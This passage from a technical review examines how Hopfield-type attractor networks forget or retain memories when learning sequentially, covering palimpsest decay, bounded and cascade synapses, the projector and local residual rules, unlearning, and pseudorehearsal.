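further patterns, where e is 2.718. Whatever standard of recall one chooses, decay therefore costs about 63 percent of the capacity. Part of the loss arises because recent patterns are stronger than they need to be. The rest comes from patterns that are too weak to recall but still produce crosstalk, and at the best setting these account for 37 percent of its variance.

Mézard and colleagues show that, when recall has to be very accurate, no other schedule of fading can beat plain storage. A schedule can equal it only by keeping each pattern at full strength for a fixed time and then removing it completely. The network would need a separate copy of every pattern so that it could subtract each one when its time was up.

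Decay also has to be fast enough. If the newest pattern's signal-to-noise ratio is below about 2.5, the network cannot recall even that pattern. With 1,000 units, this happens after a long stream of patterns if d exceeds about 0.997, and the network can then recall nothing, like an overloaded Hopfield network. *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (2025) finds the same two extremes in a network of graded units, where very slow forgetting leads to a blackout and very fast forgetting leaves only a few memories.

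The network can recall more patterns at the beginning, when no old patterns interfere. Mézard and colleagues calculated that, at a near-optimal setting, an initially blank network can recall everything it has learned up to about 0.067N patterns. As more arrive, the number it can recall falls to its permanent level. Marinari and colleagues saw a similar peak and decline with bounded weights. A short test that starts from a blank network can therefore overstate how many patterns the network will retain in the long run.

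### Synapses with only a few strengths

So far, the lifetime of a memory has been proportional to N because d was adjusted to the size of the network, so that each new pattern changes the weights by a smaller fraction in a larger network. If d stays at 0.99, enlarging the network from 1,000 to 10 million units extends a memory's lifetime only from about 50 patterns to about 500. Biological synapses, the connections between nerve cells, may be unable to change by arbitrarily small amounts. Fusi and Senn (2006) argue that without such small changes, limits on synaptic strength reduce capacity so much that "only a few memories could be stored in the whole brain".

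The extreme case is a synapse with just two strengths, weak and strong. Suppose each new pattern calls for one or the other at random, and the synapse adopts the requested strength with probability q. Right after learning, the synapses match the pattern to a degree q (0 would be chance and 1 a perfect match), and each later pattern reduces this match by a factor of 1 − q. Someone who could read all M synapses would find a signal-to-noise ratio of

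q (1 − q)ᵗ √M

after t further patterns. With a million synapses and q = 0.5, the ratio starts at 500 but falls below 1 after nine patterns. If q is only 0.0027, the memory lasts for nearly 370 patterns, but its ratio is never higher than 2.7. This is the conflict between stability and plasticity in a single number: synapses that change readily record new patterns well and lose them quickly.

In 2005, Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed a cascade model to slow forgetting. Each synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden states that make the synapse progressively harder to switch. A synapse moves into a deeper state when new patterns repeatedly require the strength it already has. At any moment, synapses in shallow states can record new patterns while those in deep states preserve old ones. Because the synapses forget at many different rates, a memory fades roughly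 as a power of its age instead of exponentially.

Benna and Fusi's 2016 model synapse works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the connection's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The change spreads slowly along the row, through ever larger beakers and ever narrower tubes, and flows back to influence the first beaker long afterwards. A memory's signal therefore falls only as one over the square root of its age t. The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly √(M/t), which stays above 1 until t is comparable to M.

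The models scale as follows with the number of synapses M, leaving out constant factors.

| Type of synapse | Signal-to-noise ratio of a new memory | Lifetime of a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, fixed q | √M | log M |
| Two strengths, q reduced in proportion to 1/√M | constant | √M |
| Cascade (Fusi, Drew and Abbott) | nearly √M | about √M |
| Coupled variables (Benna and Fusi) | √M | nearly M |

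The cascade makes new memories much stronger without shortening their lifetimes, and Benna and Fusi's model also makes them last longer. But most such estimates assume an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse, as Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel (2023) point out in *Forgetting Leads to Chaos in Attractor Networks*. In an attractor network, each unit's value must be recovered from its own incoming connections. A network of 1,000 units has about a million weights, but only 999 of them feed any one unit, so for actual recall the relevant M is closer to N. The longest lifetime that Benna and Fusi's synapses can provide is then nearly proportional to N. Finely graded weights with a well-chosen d already achieve this, though their newest memories are much weaker and each weight has to change in smaller steps as the network grows.

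### Sparse activity

Overwriting also slows when each memory changes fewer synapses. If a fraction f of the units is active in a pattern, and learning strengthens only the connections between active units, then each pattern changes about f² of the connections. That is a quarter of them when half the units are active, and one in 10,000 when 1 percent are.

Auer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, worked out how readily synapses should change at each level of activity. Their network links 1,000 input units to 1,000 output units through synapses that are either on or off. When it learns a pair of patterns, each synapse that is off between an active input and an active output switches on with probability η. Other synapses onto the active outputs then switch off at random, which keeps the number of working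 synapses per output constant but gradually erases old memories.

With 2.5 percent of the units active on each side, memories lasted longest at an η of 0.6. Below about 0.25, the network could not recall a pair even immediately after learning it, and above 0.6, new pairs erased old ones too quickly. The best η was higher for sparser patterns because, according to Auer and colleagues' equations, sparser patterns erase old memories more slowly. Each time an output unit takes part in a new memory, its trace of an old one shrinks by a fraction f_in η/c, where f_in is the fraction of inputs that are active and c, here 0.2, is the fraction of inputs connected to each output. With η at 0.6 and 2.5 percent of units active, the trace shrinks by 7.5 percent each time, but a given output unit takes part in only one memory in 40. On average, the trace takes about 530 new pairs to shrink by 63 percent,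 compared with about 33 when 10 percent of units are active at the same η.

Making the patterns sparser helps only up to a point. If too few inputs are active, they cannot reliably drive the right outputs, and the lifetime falls to zero. Sparser outputs had no such drawback in the range that Auer and colleagues tested. Their network has no loops and therefore no attractors, so its lifetimes do not carry over directly to an attractor network. But it also forgets in order of age, which shows that this kind of forgetting comes from the way the synapses change and does not require attractors.

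### Several networks with different timescales

Fiebig and Lansner (2014), in *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*, spread the timescales over three attractor networks instead of building them into each synapse. The first network models the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory. It has 50 units and learns with a time constant of three minutes, so it can store an item after a single exposure but retains only the last five to seven. The second models the hippocampus, which is needed to form lasting memories, and has 250 units and a time constant of three hours. The third models long-term storage in the rest of the cortex, and has 500 units and a time constant of six days. These time constants are estimates, not measurements of synapses.

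All three of Fiebig and Lansner's networks use a Bayesian learning rule that tracks how often units are active together and gradually discounts older evidence. *A palimpsest memory based on an incremental Bayesian learning rule* introduced this approach in a single attractor network, whose capacity depended on how quickly it learned. The slowest of the three networks would hardly register a single event, so the faster networks replay their memories to the slower ones. In the first two networks, active units become less responsive, so the activity moves from one attractor to another without any outside signal. The first network trains the second in this way during simulated reflection, and the second trains the third during simulated sleep.

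A memory can thus outlast the network that first stored it. When Fiebig and Lansner disabled the middle network, the model lost recent memories but kept older ones, as patients with hippocampal damage do. Fiebig and Lansner argue that a large, slow network only postpones catastrophic forgetting, and that every network in the chain still has to forget as readily as it learns. Their system can run indefinitely because even the long-term network slowly overwrites its contents.

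### Old memories that no longer settle

In the networks described so far, the activity either comes to rest at a memory or fails to recall it. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found that a network of graded units with decaying weights can also recall a memory without its activity coming to rest. Each unit receives input from K others chosen at random, where K is very small compared with N. Most connections between units run in only one direction, so the weights are not symmetric and the activity need not come to rest.

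When the network recalls a recent memory, it settles into a fixed state. When it recalls an older one, its activity can remain chaotic, which means that it fluctuates without ever repeating and that tiny differences between two starting states grow. The memory can still be identified from a weighted sum of the activities, because the overlap between the whole network's activity and the stored pattern stays nearly constant while single units fluctuate. The chaotic states are therefore attractors in the broader sense of a set of states within which the activity remains.

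Age has this effect because the signal that holds the units near their stored values weakens while the crosstalk stays strong. The speed of forgetting decides whether a memory goes through the chaotic stage at all. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues measure it by τ, the number of new patterns, as a multiple of K, after which an old pattern's strength has fallen by 63 percent. At one strength of learning, they found that:

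- with τ below 0.34, memories remain fixed states until the network loses them;
- between 0.34 and 0.68, memories begin as fixed states and become chaotic with age;
- between 0.68 and 1.58, even the newest memory is chaotic;
- above 1.58, the network can't recall anything.

The network retains the most memories at a τ of about 0.6, where fixed and chaotic memories coexist. Beyond a certain age, a chaotic memory becomes unstable, and the network typically ends up in one of the most recent memories instead. This failure is harder to notice than the collapse of an overloaded network because the network still retrieves a stored memory, though not the one that was cued.

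This network can recall at most about 0.18K patterns, compared with about 0.9K for the same kind of network without decay. Decay therefore reduces capacity even more than in the fully connected case. The main simulations used a million units with about 28 connections each, so the network could recall only about the last five patterns. The theory predicts capacity accurately only when connections are this sparse. In simulations without decay, denser networks lost their memories before reaching the chaotic stage.

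Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also simulated a more realistic network of 150,000 units, each with several hundred connections, and based its learning rule and response curve on recordings of real neurons. Old memories again became chaotic before they disappeared, and moderate noise hardly changed the capacity. They predict that neural recordings will show stronger and faster fluctuations when an animal holds an older memory in mind. They also predict that when the animal makes a mistake, its neural activity will often settle into a more recent memory.

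### Orderly forgetting or retention?

Palimpsest networks solve overload, but critics can fairly object that they do so by forgetting. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that overwriting old memories prevents catastrophic forgetting in a Hopfield network but is the problem itself in most other artificial networks.

A palimpsest rule can make sequential learning worse than plain Hebbian storage does, because decay erases old patterns even when the network has room for them. Suppose a network of 1,000 units learns 40 random patterns as a first task and 60 more as a second. With plain Hebbian storage, it can recall all 100 because it is still below capacity. With d = 0.99, it can recall only about the newest 50, so it has lost the entire first task.

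A finite network that never stops learning has to lose something, and a palimpsest loses its oldest memories, which is better than losing all of them. The 2024 review therefore regards gradual forgetting as healthy in a Hopfield network. This argument is convincing when new patterns keep arriving and recent ones matter most, as in working memory. It is much weaker when a network has to learn a limited number of tasks and remain good at all of them, because a memory's age is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping.

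Repetition can partly prevent this forgetting. Mézard and colleagues calculated that when one pattern keeps returning in a stream of new ones, the network can tolerate gaps much longer than the lifetime of a pattern presented once, because each repetition adds to whatever remains of the earlier ones. For 1,000 units and d = 0.99, a pattern presented once lasts for about 48 further patterns, but one that returns at least once every 95 or so is never lost. If a whole set of patterns repeats many times, and each repetition changes the weights very slightly, the network's capacity approaches that of plain storage. The decay rule can therefore preserve an old task indefinitely, but only if the network keeps receiving that task.

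## The view that learning only the unpredicted part protects old memories

A palimpsest network makes room for new patterns by letting old ones fade. Another approach is to learn only the residual, the part of each new pattern that the existing weights do not predict. When they already predict most of the pattern, learning the rest should do less damage to old memories. The exact form of this approach, the projector rule, lets a network of N units learn up to N patterns one after another without disturbing any of them. Spisak and Friston have derived a simpler rule that approximates it, using only information available at each connection. But the simpler rule can badly damage old patterns when new ones resemble them, unless the old ones keep returning.

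### The projector rule

Hebbian storage produces crosstalk because patterns overlap. Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus (1985), in *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks*, started from the states that the network should remember and calculated weights that guarantee their stability. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, write these weights as

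wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ (C⁻¹)[p,q] qⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of stored patterns p and q, including each pattern paired with itself. C is the table of overlaps between the patterns, and C⁻¹ is its matrix inverse. If the patterns do not overlap at all, the formula reduces to the Hebbian sum. If they do, the inverse cancels the crosstalk exactly.

The name comes from geometry. A state of N units is a point in N-dimensional space, and the stored patterns span a flat subspace that contains every weighted sum of them. The weights project any state onto the nearest point in this subspace. A stored pattern already lies in the subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Each unit's input then equals its own value, and every margin is exactly 1, however many other patterns the network stores.

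The patterns only have to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so they can be very similar. The three altered checkerboards that a Hebbian network merges into one would all be stable under the projector rule, provided they are independent.

At most N patterns can be independent in a space of N dimensions, so the capacity is N, about seven times the Hebbian limit. Kanter and Sompolinsky (1987), in *Associative recall of memory without errors*, analysed a version of the network whose energy is the squared distance between its state and the subspace. They found that the stored patterns have the lowest energy at any load below 1, but their basins shrink steadily to nothing as the load approaches 1.

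The self-connections show why the basins shrink. In a projector network their average weight is P/N, as under the Hebbian rule. If one unit is wrong and the rest are right, the push towards its correct value is about 1 − 2P/N, which turns negative once P exceeds half of N. Without self-connections the push is about 1 − P/N, so it stays positive for longer but still falls to zero as P approaches N. With N independent patterns, the patterns span the whole space and each unit receives only its own value as input, so every possible state is stable and the network can't correct errors.

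### Adding patterns one at a time

The formula seems to need all the patterns at once, but a network can also build up the same weights one pattern at a time. Suppose it already stores some patterns by the projector rule and a new pattern b arrives. The inputs that b produces are the part of b that the old patterns account for. Subtracting them from b leaves the residual r. The network then adds

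rᵢrⱼ / (r·r)

to each weight, where r·r is the sum of the squared residuals.

A network of four units makes this concrete. It keeps its self-connections for simplicity and has stored a = (1, 1, 1, 1), so every weight is 1/4. The new pattern is b = (1, 1, 1, −1), whose overlap with a is 0.5. When the network is in state b, each unit receives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The residual is therefore

r = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5),

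and r·r is 3. Adding rᵢrⱼ/3 to the weights brings the inputs for b to exactly (1, 1, 1, −1). The inputs for a do not change, because the change in each is proportional to r·a, which is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

With the new weights, each of the first three units receives the average of those three units' values, and the fourth unit receives only its own value. This makes sense because a and b agree on the first three units, so those units carry no information about the fourth.

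The residual is orthogonal to every stored pattern, however many there are, so the exact update never changes the margins of old patterns. The update uses only the current weights and the new pattern, with no record of earlier ones. A projector network that learns this way has no sequential forgetting for up to N independent patterns.

The update is hard to implement in a brain or a simple circuit, however. To change the weight from unit j to unit i, the connection needs the residuals of both units and a sum over the entire network. A local rule would use only quantities available at the two ends of the connection. The obvious candidate multiplies the residual of the receiving unit by the activity of the sending one:

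change in wᵢⱼ = rᵢbⱼ / N.

This rule is the delta rule under another name. In *Specification and Implementation of a Digital Hopfield-Type Associative Memory with On-Chip Training*, Johannet, Personnaz and colleagues chose it for a 64-unit memory chip because it needs little extra circuitry.

### Spisak and Friston's self-orthogonalizing network

In *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, Spisak and Friston (2026) derive a rule of the same form from a much more general starting point, the free energy principle. This is Friston's proposal that anything that persists while staying distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its input. Free energy measures how poor this inference is. It is high when the system's expectations fit its input poorly, or when fitting the input takes the system far from its prior expectations.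 Low free energy therefore requires a model that is both accurate and simple.

Spisak and Friston apply this to each unit of a network, treating the other units as its surroundings. The activity sᵢ of a unit can take any value between −1 and 1 and is partly random. Minimising the unit's free energy gives its average activity as

ŝᵢ = L(biasᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ), with L(x) = coth(x) − 1/x.

The bias includes any input from outside the network. L is an S-shaped function: a total input of 3 gives an average activity of 0.67, and a total of 10 gives 0.9. A precision parameter multiplies the total input, so higher precision makes the activity less random. With symmetric weights, this is a noisy Hopfield network with graded units.

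Minimising the same free energy by changing the weights, through gradient descent, gives the learning rule:

change in wᵢⱼ ∝ sᵢsⱼ − ŝᵢsⱼ.

The first term is the observed correlation between the two units, as in Hebbian learning. The second term, which is subtracted, is the correlation the network predicts. If the prediction is already right, the weight stays the same.

Spisak and Friston argue from this rule that attractors should become approximately orthogonal, meaning they hardly overlap. Suppose the network has learned one pattern and then meets a second that resembles it. The existing weights predict the part the two share, so learning mainly adds the part of the second that is orthogonal to the first. Repeating this many times should separate the attractors and bring the weights close to those of a projector network. They conclude that the capacity should approach N, without the need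 to invert a matrix or have all the patterns available at once.

### Evidence that the attractors separate

In their first simulation, Spisak and Friston used 25 units to represent images of five by five pixels. They trained the network on two images with a correlation of 0.77, choosing one at random in each of 500 rounds. When they then started the network from each image and let it settle without noise, it reached two attractors with a correlation of −0.19. With noise switched back on, the network could restore corrupted versions of both images, and it could also reconstruct a third image by combining its attractors.

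This confirms that the rule can separate memories, but the attractors are no longer the memories themselves. Because the two images are so similar and their attractors so different, at least one attractor must correlate with its own image at no more than 0.86. The network compensates by averaging its noisy activity while the cue remains present as a bias, which is a different kind of recall from settling into a stored pattern.

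The second simulation shows that separation depends on the settings. Spisak and Friston trained a network of 64 units on ten handwritten digits, one example of each, with 19 levels of precision and 20 strengths of input, 380 combinations in all. They tested each network on noisy versions of the ten training images and of 1,787 digits that it had never seen. Three regimes emerged:

- At high precision, the attractors closely matched the training images. The network recognised these well but generalised less well to new digits.
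- At low precision, only one attractor remained. Recognition of the training images was worse, although the network could still improve noisy images of new digits.
- In between, the network had several roughly orthogonal attractors and did well on both tests.

Recall of the training images was best at precisions between 0.1 and 0.5, while new digits favoured values below 0.1.

At high precision, the attractors in Spisak and Friston's network reproduced the training images, overlaps included, although they call orthogonality "an unavoidable result" of minimising free energy. In the intermediate regime, some of the separation came from merging memories. In their example, the digits 5 and 7 share a single attractor. Merging removes the overlap, but the network can then tell the two digits apart only while a cue is present. Essex and colleagues would have counted the shared attractor as a blend.

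In their fifth simulation, Spisak and Friston tested capacity by increasing the number of patterns from ten to N. They measured how well the network's attractors matched the patterns and how well the network cleaned up noisy versions. Both measures remained good at loads substantially above 0.14, although they do not give a figure for the new limit. To reach large sizes, they updated all units at once, which only approximates the one-at-a-time updates in the theory. A further test used 400 photographs of 40 people's faces in a network of 4,096 units. The Hebbian rule could store random patterns at that load, about 0.1, but faces resemble one another far more than random patterns do. The network formed separate attractors and recovered faces from heavy noise.

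These are good results on overload and correlated patterns, but they provide little evidence about sequential forgetting. In the first two simulations, the training images kept reappearing in random order, so the network never had to retain some images while learning only others.

### Why separate attractors can still interfere

In the local rule, the residual determines how much the input to each receiving unit changes, but the sending units still carry the whole new pattern. Any old pattern that overlaps with the new one will therefore produce some of the new input too. The argument for orthogonality doesn't account for this overlap because it treats the weight change as if it contained only the residual.

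In the four-unit example, the local rule adds rᵢbⱼ/4 to the weights. This teaches the network b perfectly: the inputs for b become (1, 1, 1, −1), just as with the exact update. But the inputs for a change by half of r, because a and b have an overlap of 0.5. They become

(1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 0.25).

The fourth unit's margin has fallen from 1 to 0.25, although the residual was exactly orthogonal to a. The weights are also no longer symmetric. The weight from unit 1 to unit 4 is now −0.125 and the weight from unit 4 to unit 1 is 0.125, so the proof that the network always settles no longer applies.

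In this case, plain Hebbian storage harms pattern a less than the local residual rule does. Hebbian storage gives both patterns a margin of 0.5 at the fourth unit, while the residual rule gives b the full margin of 1 by reducing a's.

| How the network adds b | Fourth unit's margin for a | Fourth unit's margin for b |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local residual rule, b once | 0.25 | 1 |
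| Local residual rule, then a and b once more | 0.81 | 1 |
| Exact projector update | 1 | 1 |

For two patterns of any length with a positive overlap m, the local rule leaves the first with a margin of

1 − m − m²

at every unit where the two differ. This is negative when m exceeds about 0.62, so a single new pattern can then erase an old one. Suppose two patterns of 100 units differ at only five, which makes m equal to 0.9. Learning the second changes the inputs for the first by only 0.17 on average, but at the five units that distinguish them the margin drops to −0.71. Those units flip, and a perfect cue for the old pattern now retrieves the new one.

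This weakens Spisak and Friston's related claim that a corrupted training pattern does little damage because the network already predicts most of it and has only a small residual to learn. The residual is small on average, but it is concentrated on exactly the units where the corrupted pattern contradicts the old memory. If the network learns the corrupted pattern fully, those are the units it changes. Small learning steps help because a few presentations then move the weights only part of the way.

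Random patterns overlap much less, so one new pattern barely affects an old one, but the effects accumulate. After 100 new patterns, each learned once, the error in each unit's input is about as large as the crosstalk from 100 patterns under Hebbian storage. A single pass of the local rule stores the newest pattern but doesn't specially protect the oldest. McCallum's experiment with the delta rule showed the consequence at a high load.

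Spisak and Friston's units are noisy and have an S-shaped response, unlike the linear inputs in this calculation. This changes the size of the residual but not the other factor in the weight change, the sending unit's activity. Interference would disappear if the network's activity for the new pattern were already orthogonal to its activity for the old ones. But the external input pushes the activity towards the pattern being presented, so similar inputs initially produce similar activity, and separating their activity requires repeated training on both.

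Repetition repairs the damage. If the four-unit network is trained on a again and then b again, the fourth unit's margin for a rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and another round brings it to 0.95. Each round cuts the remaining error to a quarter, and the weights approach those of the exact projector rule. Johannet and colleagues report that the local rule also converges to the projector in larger networks when all the patterns are presented repeatedly, and that a single pass is enough if the patterns do not overlap. At a load of 0.25, the number of passes needed hardly depended on network size for unrelated patterns. For patterns with a mean overlap of 0.16, it grew almost as the square of the number of units.

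Better local rules need fewer repetitions. Blatt and Vergini (1991), in *Neural networks: A local learning prescription for arbitrary correlated patterns*, proved that their rule reaches the projector after a number of presentations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. At its fastest setting, a network of 1,000 units needs at most five presentations of each pattern, but the old patterns still have to be presented again.

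Spisak and Friston attribute continual learning to the network's spontaneous return to its own attractors, not to orthogonality alone. They tested this return in a separate simulation without new patterns. They even list projector networks among the models that forget catastrophically. However, they treat the projector rule as a batch method in that comparison, and the exact one-at-a-time update avoids catastrophic forgetting until the network has learned N independent patterns.

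### Unlearning as a route to the projector rule

A network can also move towards the projector rule after it has learned, without seeing any pattern again. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, started a Hebbian network from random states, let it settle, and then slightly weakened whatever state s it had reached:

change in wᵢⱼ = −ε sᵢsⱼ.

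This is Hebbian learning with the sign reversed and a small step ε. Researchers also call the procedure dreaming, because Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison had independently suggested that dreaming serves a similar purpose in the brain.

Hopfield and colleagues stored five memories in 32 units and set ε to 0.01, making each unlearning step 1 percent the size of a learning step. At first, the easiest memory to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made spurious attractors much rarer. The deepest valleys in the energy landscape tend to be the widest, so the network settles in them most often and unlearning weakens them most. Too much unlearning destroys the stored memories as well.

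The connection with the projector rule is clearest in a later version of unlearning. It uses the inputs hᵢ that random states produce, rather than the states in which the network settles, and subtracts a small multiple of the average of hᵢhⱼ from each weight. Plakhov and Semenov (1994), in *Neural networks: iterative unlearning algorithm converging to the projector rule matrix*, showed that this leads to the projector's weights, apart from their overall size, even though the network is shown no patterns during unlearning.

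The four-unit example shows why. Hebbian storage of a and b multiplies their sum, which represents what they share, by 1.5, and their difference, which represents what distinguishes them, by only 0.5. The projector rule would multiply both by 1. Each round of unlearning reduces each factor λ by ελ², so larger factors shrink faster and the factors become more equal. But they all shrink towards zero, which leaves the memories increasingly vulnerable to noise.

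Fachechi and colleagues added a reinforcing term to prevent this. After an amount of sleep t, a factor that started at λ becomes

(1 + t)λ / (1 + tλ).

As t increases, a factor of zero stays at zero and any positive factor approaches 1. In the example, the fourth unit's margin for both patterns equals the smaller factor, which rises from 0.5 to 0.67 at t = 1 and to 0.91 at t = 9. For random patterns in large networks, Fachechi and colleagues calculated that capacity grows from 0.138N without sleep to about 0.4N at t = 1 and 0.8N at t = 5, and they give N as the limit for very long sleep. In simulations with 1,000 units and 50 patterns, sleep also enlarged the basins.

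Sleep can therefore allow a local rule to match the exact update. Suppose a network has the projector's weights for its old patterns, adds a new pattern by the Hebbian rule, and then sleeps for long enough. The only positive factors belong to the subspace spanned by the old and new patterns together, and sleep brings them all to 1. This gives the same weights as the exact update, without presenting the old patterns again.

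Similar patterns need long sleep. If two patterns overlap by 0.9, the factor for the difference between them starts at only 0.1, and sleep has raised it to just 0.53 by t = 9. Sleep also amplifies small positive factors that come from errors in the weights, since nothing identifies them as errors. Fachechi and colleagues' rule is also not local, because the change in one weight depends on products of other weights throughout the network.

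Robins and McCallum (1999), in *The consolidation of learning during sleep*, compared unlearning with rehearsal of old memories in Hopfield-type networks. Unlearning removes unwanted associations after the network has learned new material, while rehearsal reinforces old attractors during that learning. Robins and McCallum judged rehearsal the better model of what sleep does in the brain, partly because it gives the hippocampus a role.

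### Dreaming with bounded synapses

Unlearning alone does not remove the risk of overload. In Marinari and colleagues' simulations without limits on the weights, the best amount of dreaming raised the capacity to above 0.8N with errors allowed in up to 2 percent of the units, or to about 0.6N for perfect recall. Beyond that capacity, the network again lost everything. The best amount of dreaming also depended on the load.

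Marinari and colleagues then combined dreaming with Parisi's bounded weights. The network first learned all its patterns, then dreamed in steps a hundredth as strong as the learning steps. At a load of 0.4, their extrapolation to very large networks showed that dreaming raised the number of recallable patterns from 0.043N to 0.139N. For 1,000 units, their fitted curves give about 45 patterns without dreaming and 142 with it. The capacity with dreaming is almost exactly the limit of plain Hebbian storage, but recall doesn't collapse when the network learns more patterns than that limit.

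With dreaming, the palimpsest network still lost its oldest patterns, but later. Dreaming would therefore protect the memory of a first task only if the tasks that followed were short enough.

Bounding the weights also made dreaming easier to tune. When Marinari and colleagues alternated learning and dreaming, a network with unlimited weights worked well only if the two were almost exactly balanced. With bounded weights and dreaming steps a tenth as strong as learning steps, performance was best over a wide range, from 20 to 40 learning steps and 50 to 120 dreaming steps per cycle. Marinari and colleagues argue that evolution could find such a broad optimum more easily than a narrow one. But each learning step used a pattern drawn at random from the whole set, so the old patterns kept returning here too.

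## The view that a network preserves memories by revisiting them

Local learning rules protect old patterns mainly when those patterns keep returning, and in most of the experiments so far the researchers presented them again. An attractor network may be able to revisit old patterns on its own, because when it is left alone or started from a random state, its activity settles into an attractor, which is often a stored memory. Learning during these visits could repair some of the damage that newer patterns have done.

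In the four-unit network that learned a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and then b = (1, 1, 1, −1) by the local residual rule, learning b lowered the margin of a at the fourth unit from 1 to 0.25. The margin is still positive, so a is still an attractor. Of the 16 possible starting states, four settle into a, four into b, and four into each of their mirror images. When the network reaches a, its fourth unit has a value of 1 but an input of only 0.25, and the rule can use the difference to adjust the weights. Training on the recalled state therefore repairs a exactly as well as training on the original. The mirror images work too, because reversing every sign leaves the weight change the same.

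This repair works only until new learning makes a margin negative, because the network then cannot produce a correct copy of the old pattern. A single lesson on a very similar pattern can be enough to cause this. The network must therefore revisit its memories before a margin becomes negative, or collect copies of them in advance.

### Pseudorehearsal in a Hopfield network

In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed collecting copies before new training, for networks in which activity passes once from input to output. The method feeds random inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and mixes these pairs with the new training material. Robins called this pseudorehearsal because it retrains the network on items that the network itself generated. Robins and McCallum adapted the method to Hopfield networks in 1998, and McCallum's thesis repeats and extends that work.

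The most direct adaptation made matters worse. McCallum started the network from random states, updated it once, and trained it to reproduce each of these single steps. It then forgot faster than with no rehearsal at all. One step from a random state reflects the slope of the energy landscape at that point, but the memories are the low points. The version that works lets the network settle first:

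1. Train the network on a first set of patterns.
2. Start it from a random state, let it settle, and keep a copy of the resting state. Repeat this until there are enough copies, for example 256.
3. Mix the copies with the next new pattern.
4. Train on the mixture until the errors are small enough or a set number of rounds has passed.
5. Collect fresh copies before learning the next pattern.

The copies need temporary storage, but the original patterns can be discarded. Ans and Rousset used a similar idea in networks trained by backpropagation. They let random activity circulate towards the network's attractors, then used the result for rehearsal. Other researchers have added replay to networks trained by equilibrium propagation, which compares a free resting state with one nudged towards the right answer. Researchers have also added pseudorehearsal to dense associative memories, Hopfield-type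 networks with much larger capacity.

Rehearsal helps only if the learning rule's weight changes depend on what the network has already learned. Training on a whole set of patterns a second time under the plain Hebbian rule doubles every weight, which changes none of the attractors. Robins and McCallum therefore used a perceptron-type rule, which changes a unit's incoming weights when the unit takes the wrong value. Their version gradually reduces the influence of large errors, so the network stops making large weight changes for patterns it cannot fit. McCallum's thesis uses the plain delta rule instead. Because the units have thresholds, a unit's error is zero as soon as it takes the right value, and the rule then leaves its incoming weights unchanged.

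Without rehearsal, a network using this rule loses old patterns faster the more it holds. After a network of 100 units had learned 90 random patterns, learning ten more left only about five stable.

McCallum tested pseudorehearsal with the same sequence as in his 64-unit delta-rule experiment, teaching the network 44 patterns together and then 20 more one at a time. The patterns were letters and other characters on an eight-by-eight grid of units, and the network rehearsed 256 resting states with each new one. Pseudorehearsal prevented the sudden loss that otherwise followed the first few additions, but the old characters still disappeared more gradually. At the end, about 20 of the 64 characters were stable, including about 15 of the 20 new ones but only about five of the original 44. The network learned nearly all 64 when McCallum rehearsed every earlier character from an outside list,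 so a lack of capacity does not explain the loss.

### How false memories can preserve real ones

Many of the states that a Hopfield network settles into are spurious attractors rather than real memories, but rehearsing them can still protect the real ones. McCallum removed every real memory from the rehearsal material, and training on the spurious states alone protected the stored characters fairly well.

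The reason is that many spurious attractors are blends of memories and retain information about them. Suppose a network stores three patterns p, q and r. One spurious attractor, M, takes the majority value of p, q and r at each unit. Another, A, takes the majority of p, q and the mirror image of r. A third, B, takes the majority of p, r and the mirror image of q. These blends differ from p in the following cases:

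- M differs from p only where q and r both differ from p.
- A differs from p only where q differs from p and r agrees with it.
- B differs from p only where r differs from p and q agrees with it.

At any unit, at most one of the three blends M, A and B can differ from p, so their majority is p. Similarly, the majority of M, A and the mirror image of B is q, and the majority of M, B and the mirror image of A is r. A new network that learns only the three blends has the original memories among its own spurious attractors, and McCallum's simulations with Hebbian learning confirmed this.

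Rehearsing blends can keep a memory stable, but the recovered memory is easier to disrupt than the original. In a large network that stores p directly, along with two unrelated patterns, the margin of p is close to 1 at every unit. If the network stores the blends instead, the margin is 1.5 at the quarter of the units where all three blends agree, and 0.5 at the rest.

### Large basins and unequal rehearsal

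A more serious objection is that a network visits some memories much more often than others. Hopfield and colleagues used unlearning to reduce this inequality. The probability that a random start reaches a memory equals the share of all states that lie in its basin. 256 random starts will miss a memory 8 percent of the time if its basin contains 1 percent of all states, and 77 percent of the time if it contains 0.1 percent. In McCallum's test with the characters, 256 starts found only about half of the stored patterns that were still stable.

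With Hebbian learning, this inequality grows, because each visit strengthens the memory and enlarges its basin, making the next random start more likely to reach it again. McCallum cites Martijn Meeter's 2003 study of such "runaway" rehearsal, in which one pattern receives all the reinforcement and becomes the only stable one. Meeter suggested suppressing the weights during rehearsal, capping them, or combining rehearsal with unlearning, but McCallum reports that these helped only marginally.

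An error-correcting rule limits this runaway because a memory that is already stable gains nothing from another visit. However, the rule corrects a memory only after some unit takes the wrong value. Before that happens, new learning can use up most of the memory's margin and shrink its basin. Random starts then stop finding the memory, so it is no longer rehearsed when it needs to be. McCallum saw this when he rehearsed only the real memories that the network had found, leaving out the spurious states, and the number of stable memories fell. There were also too few rehearsal items, sometimes only 10 to 15 instead of 256, to hold the rest of the landscape in place.

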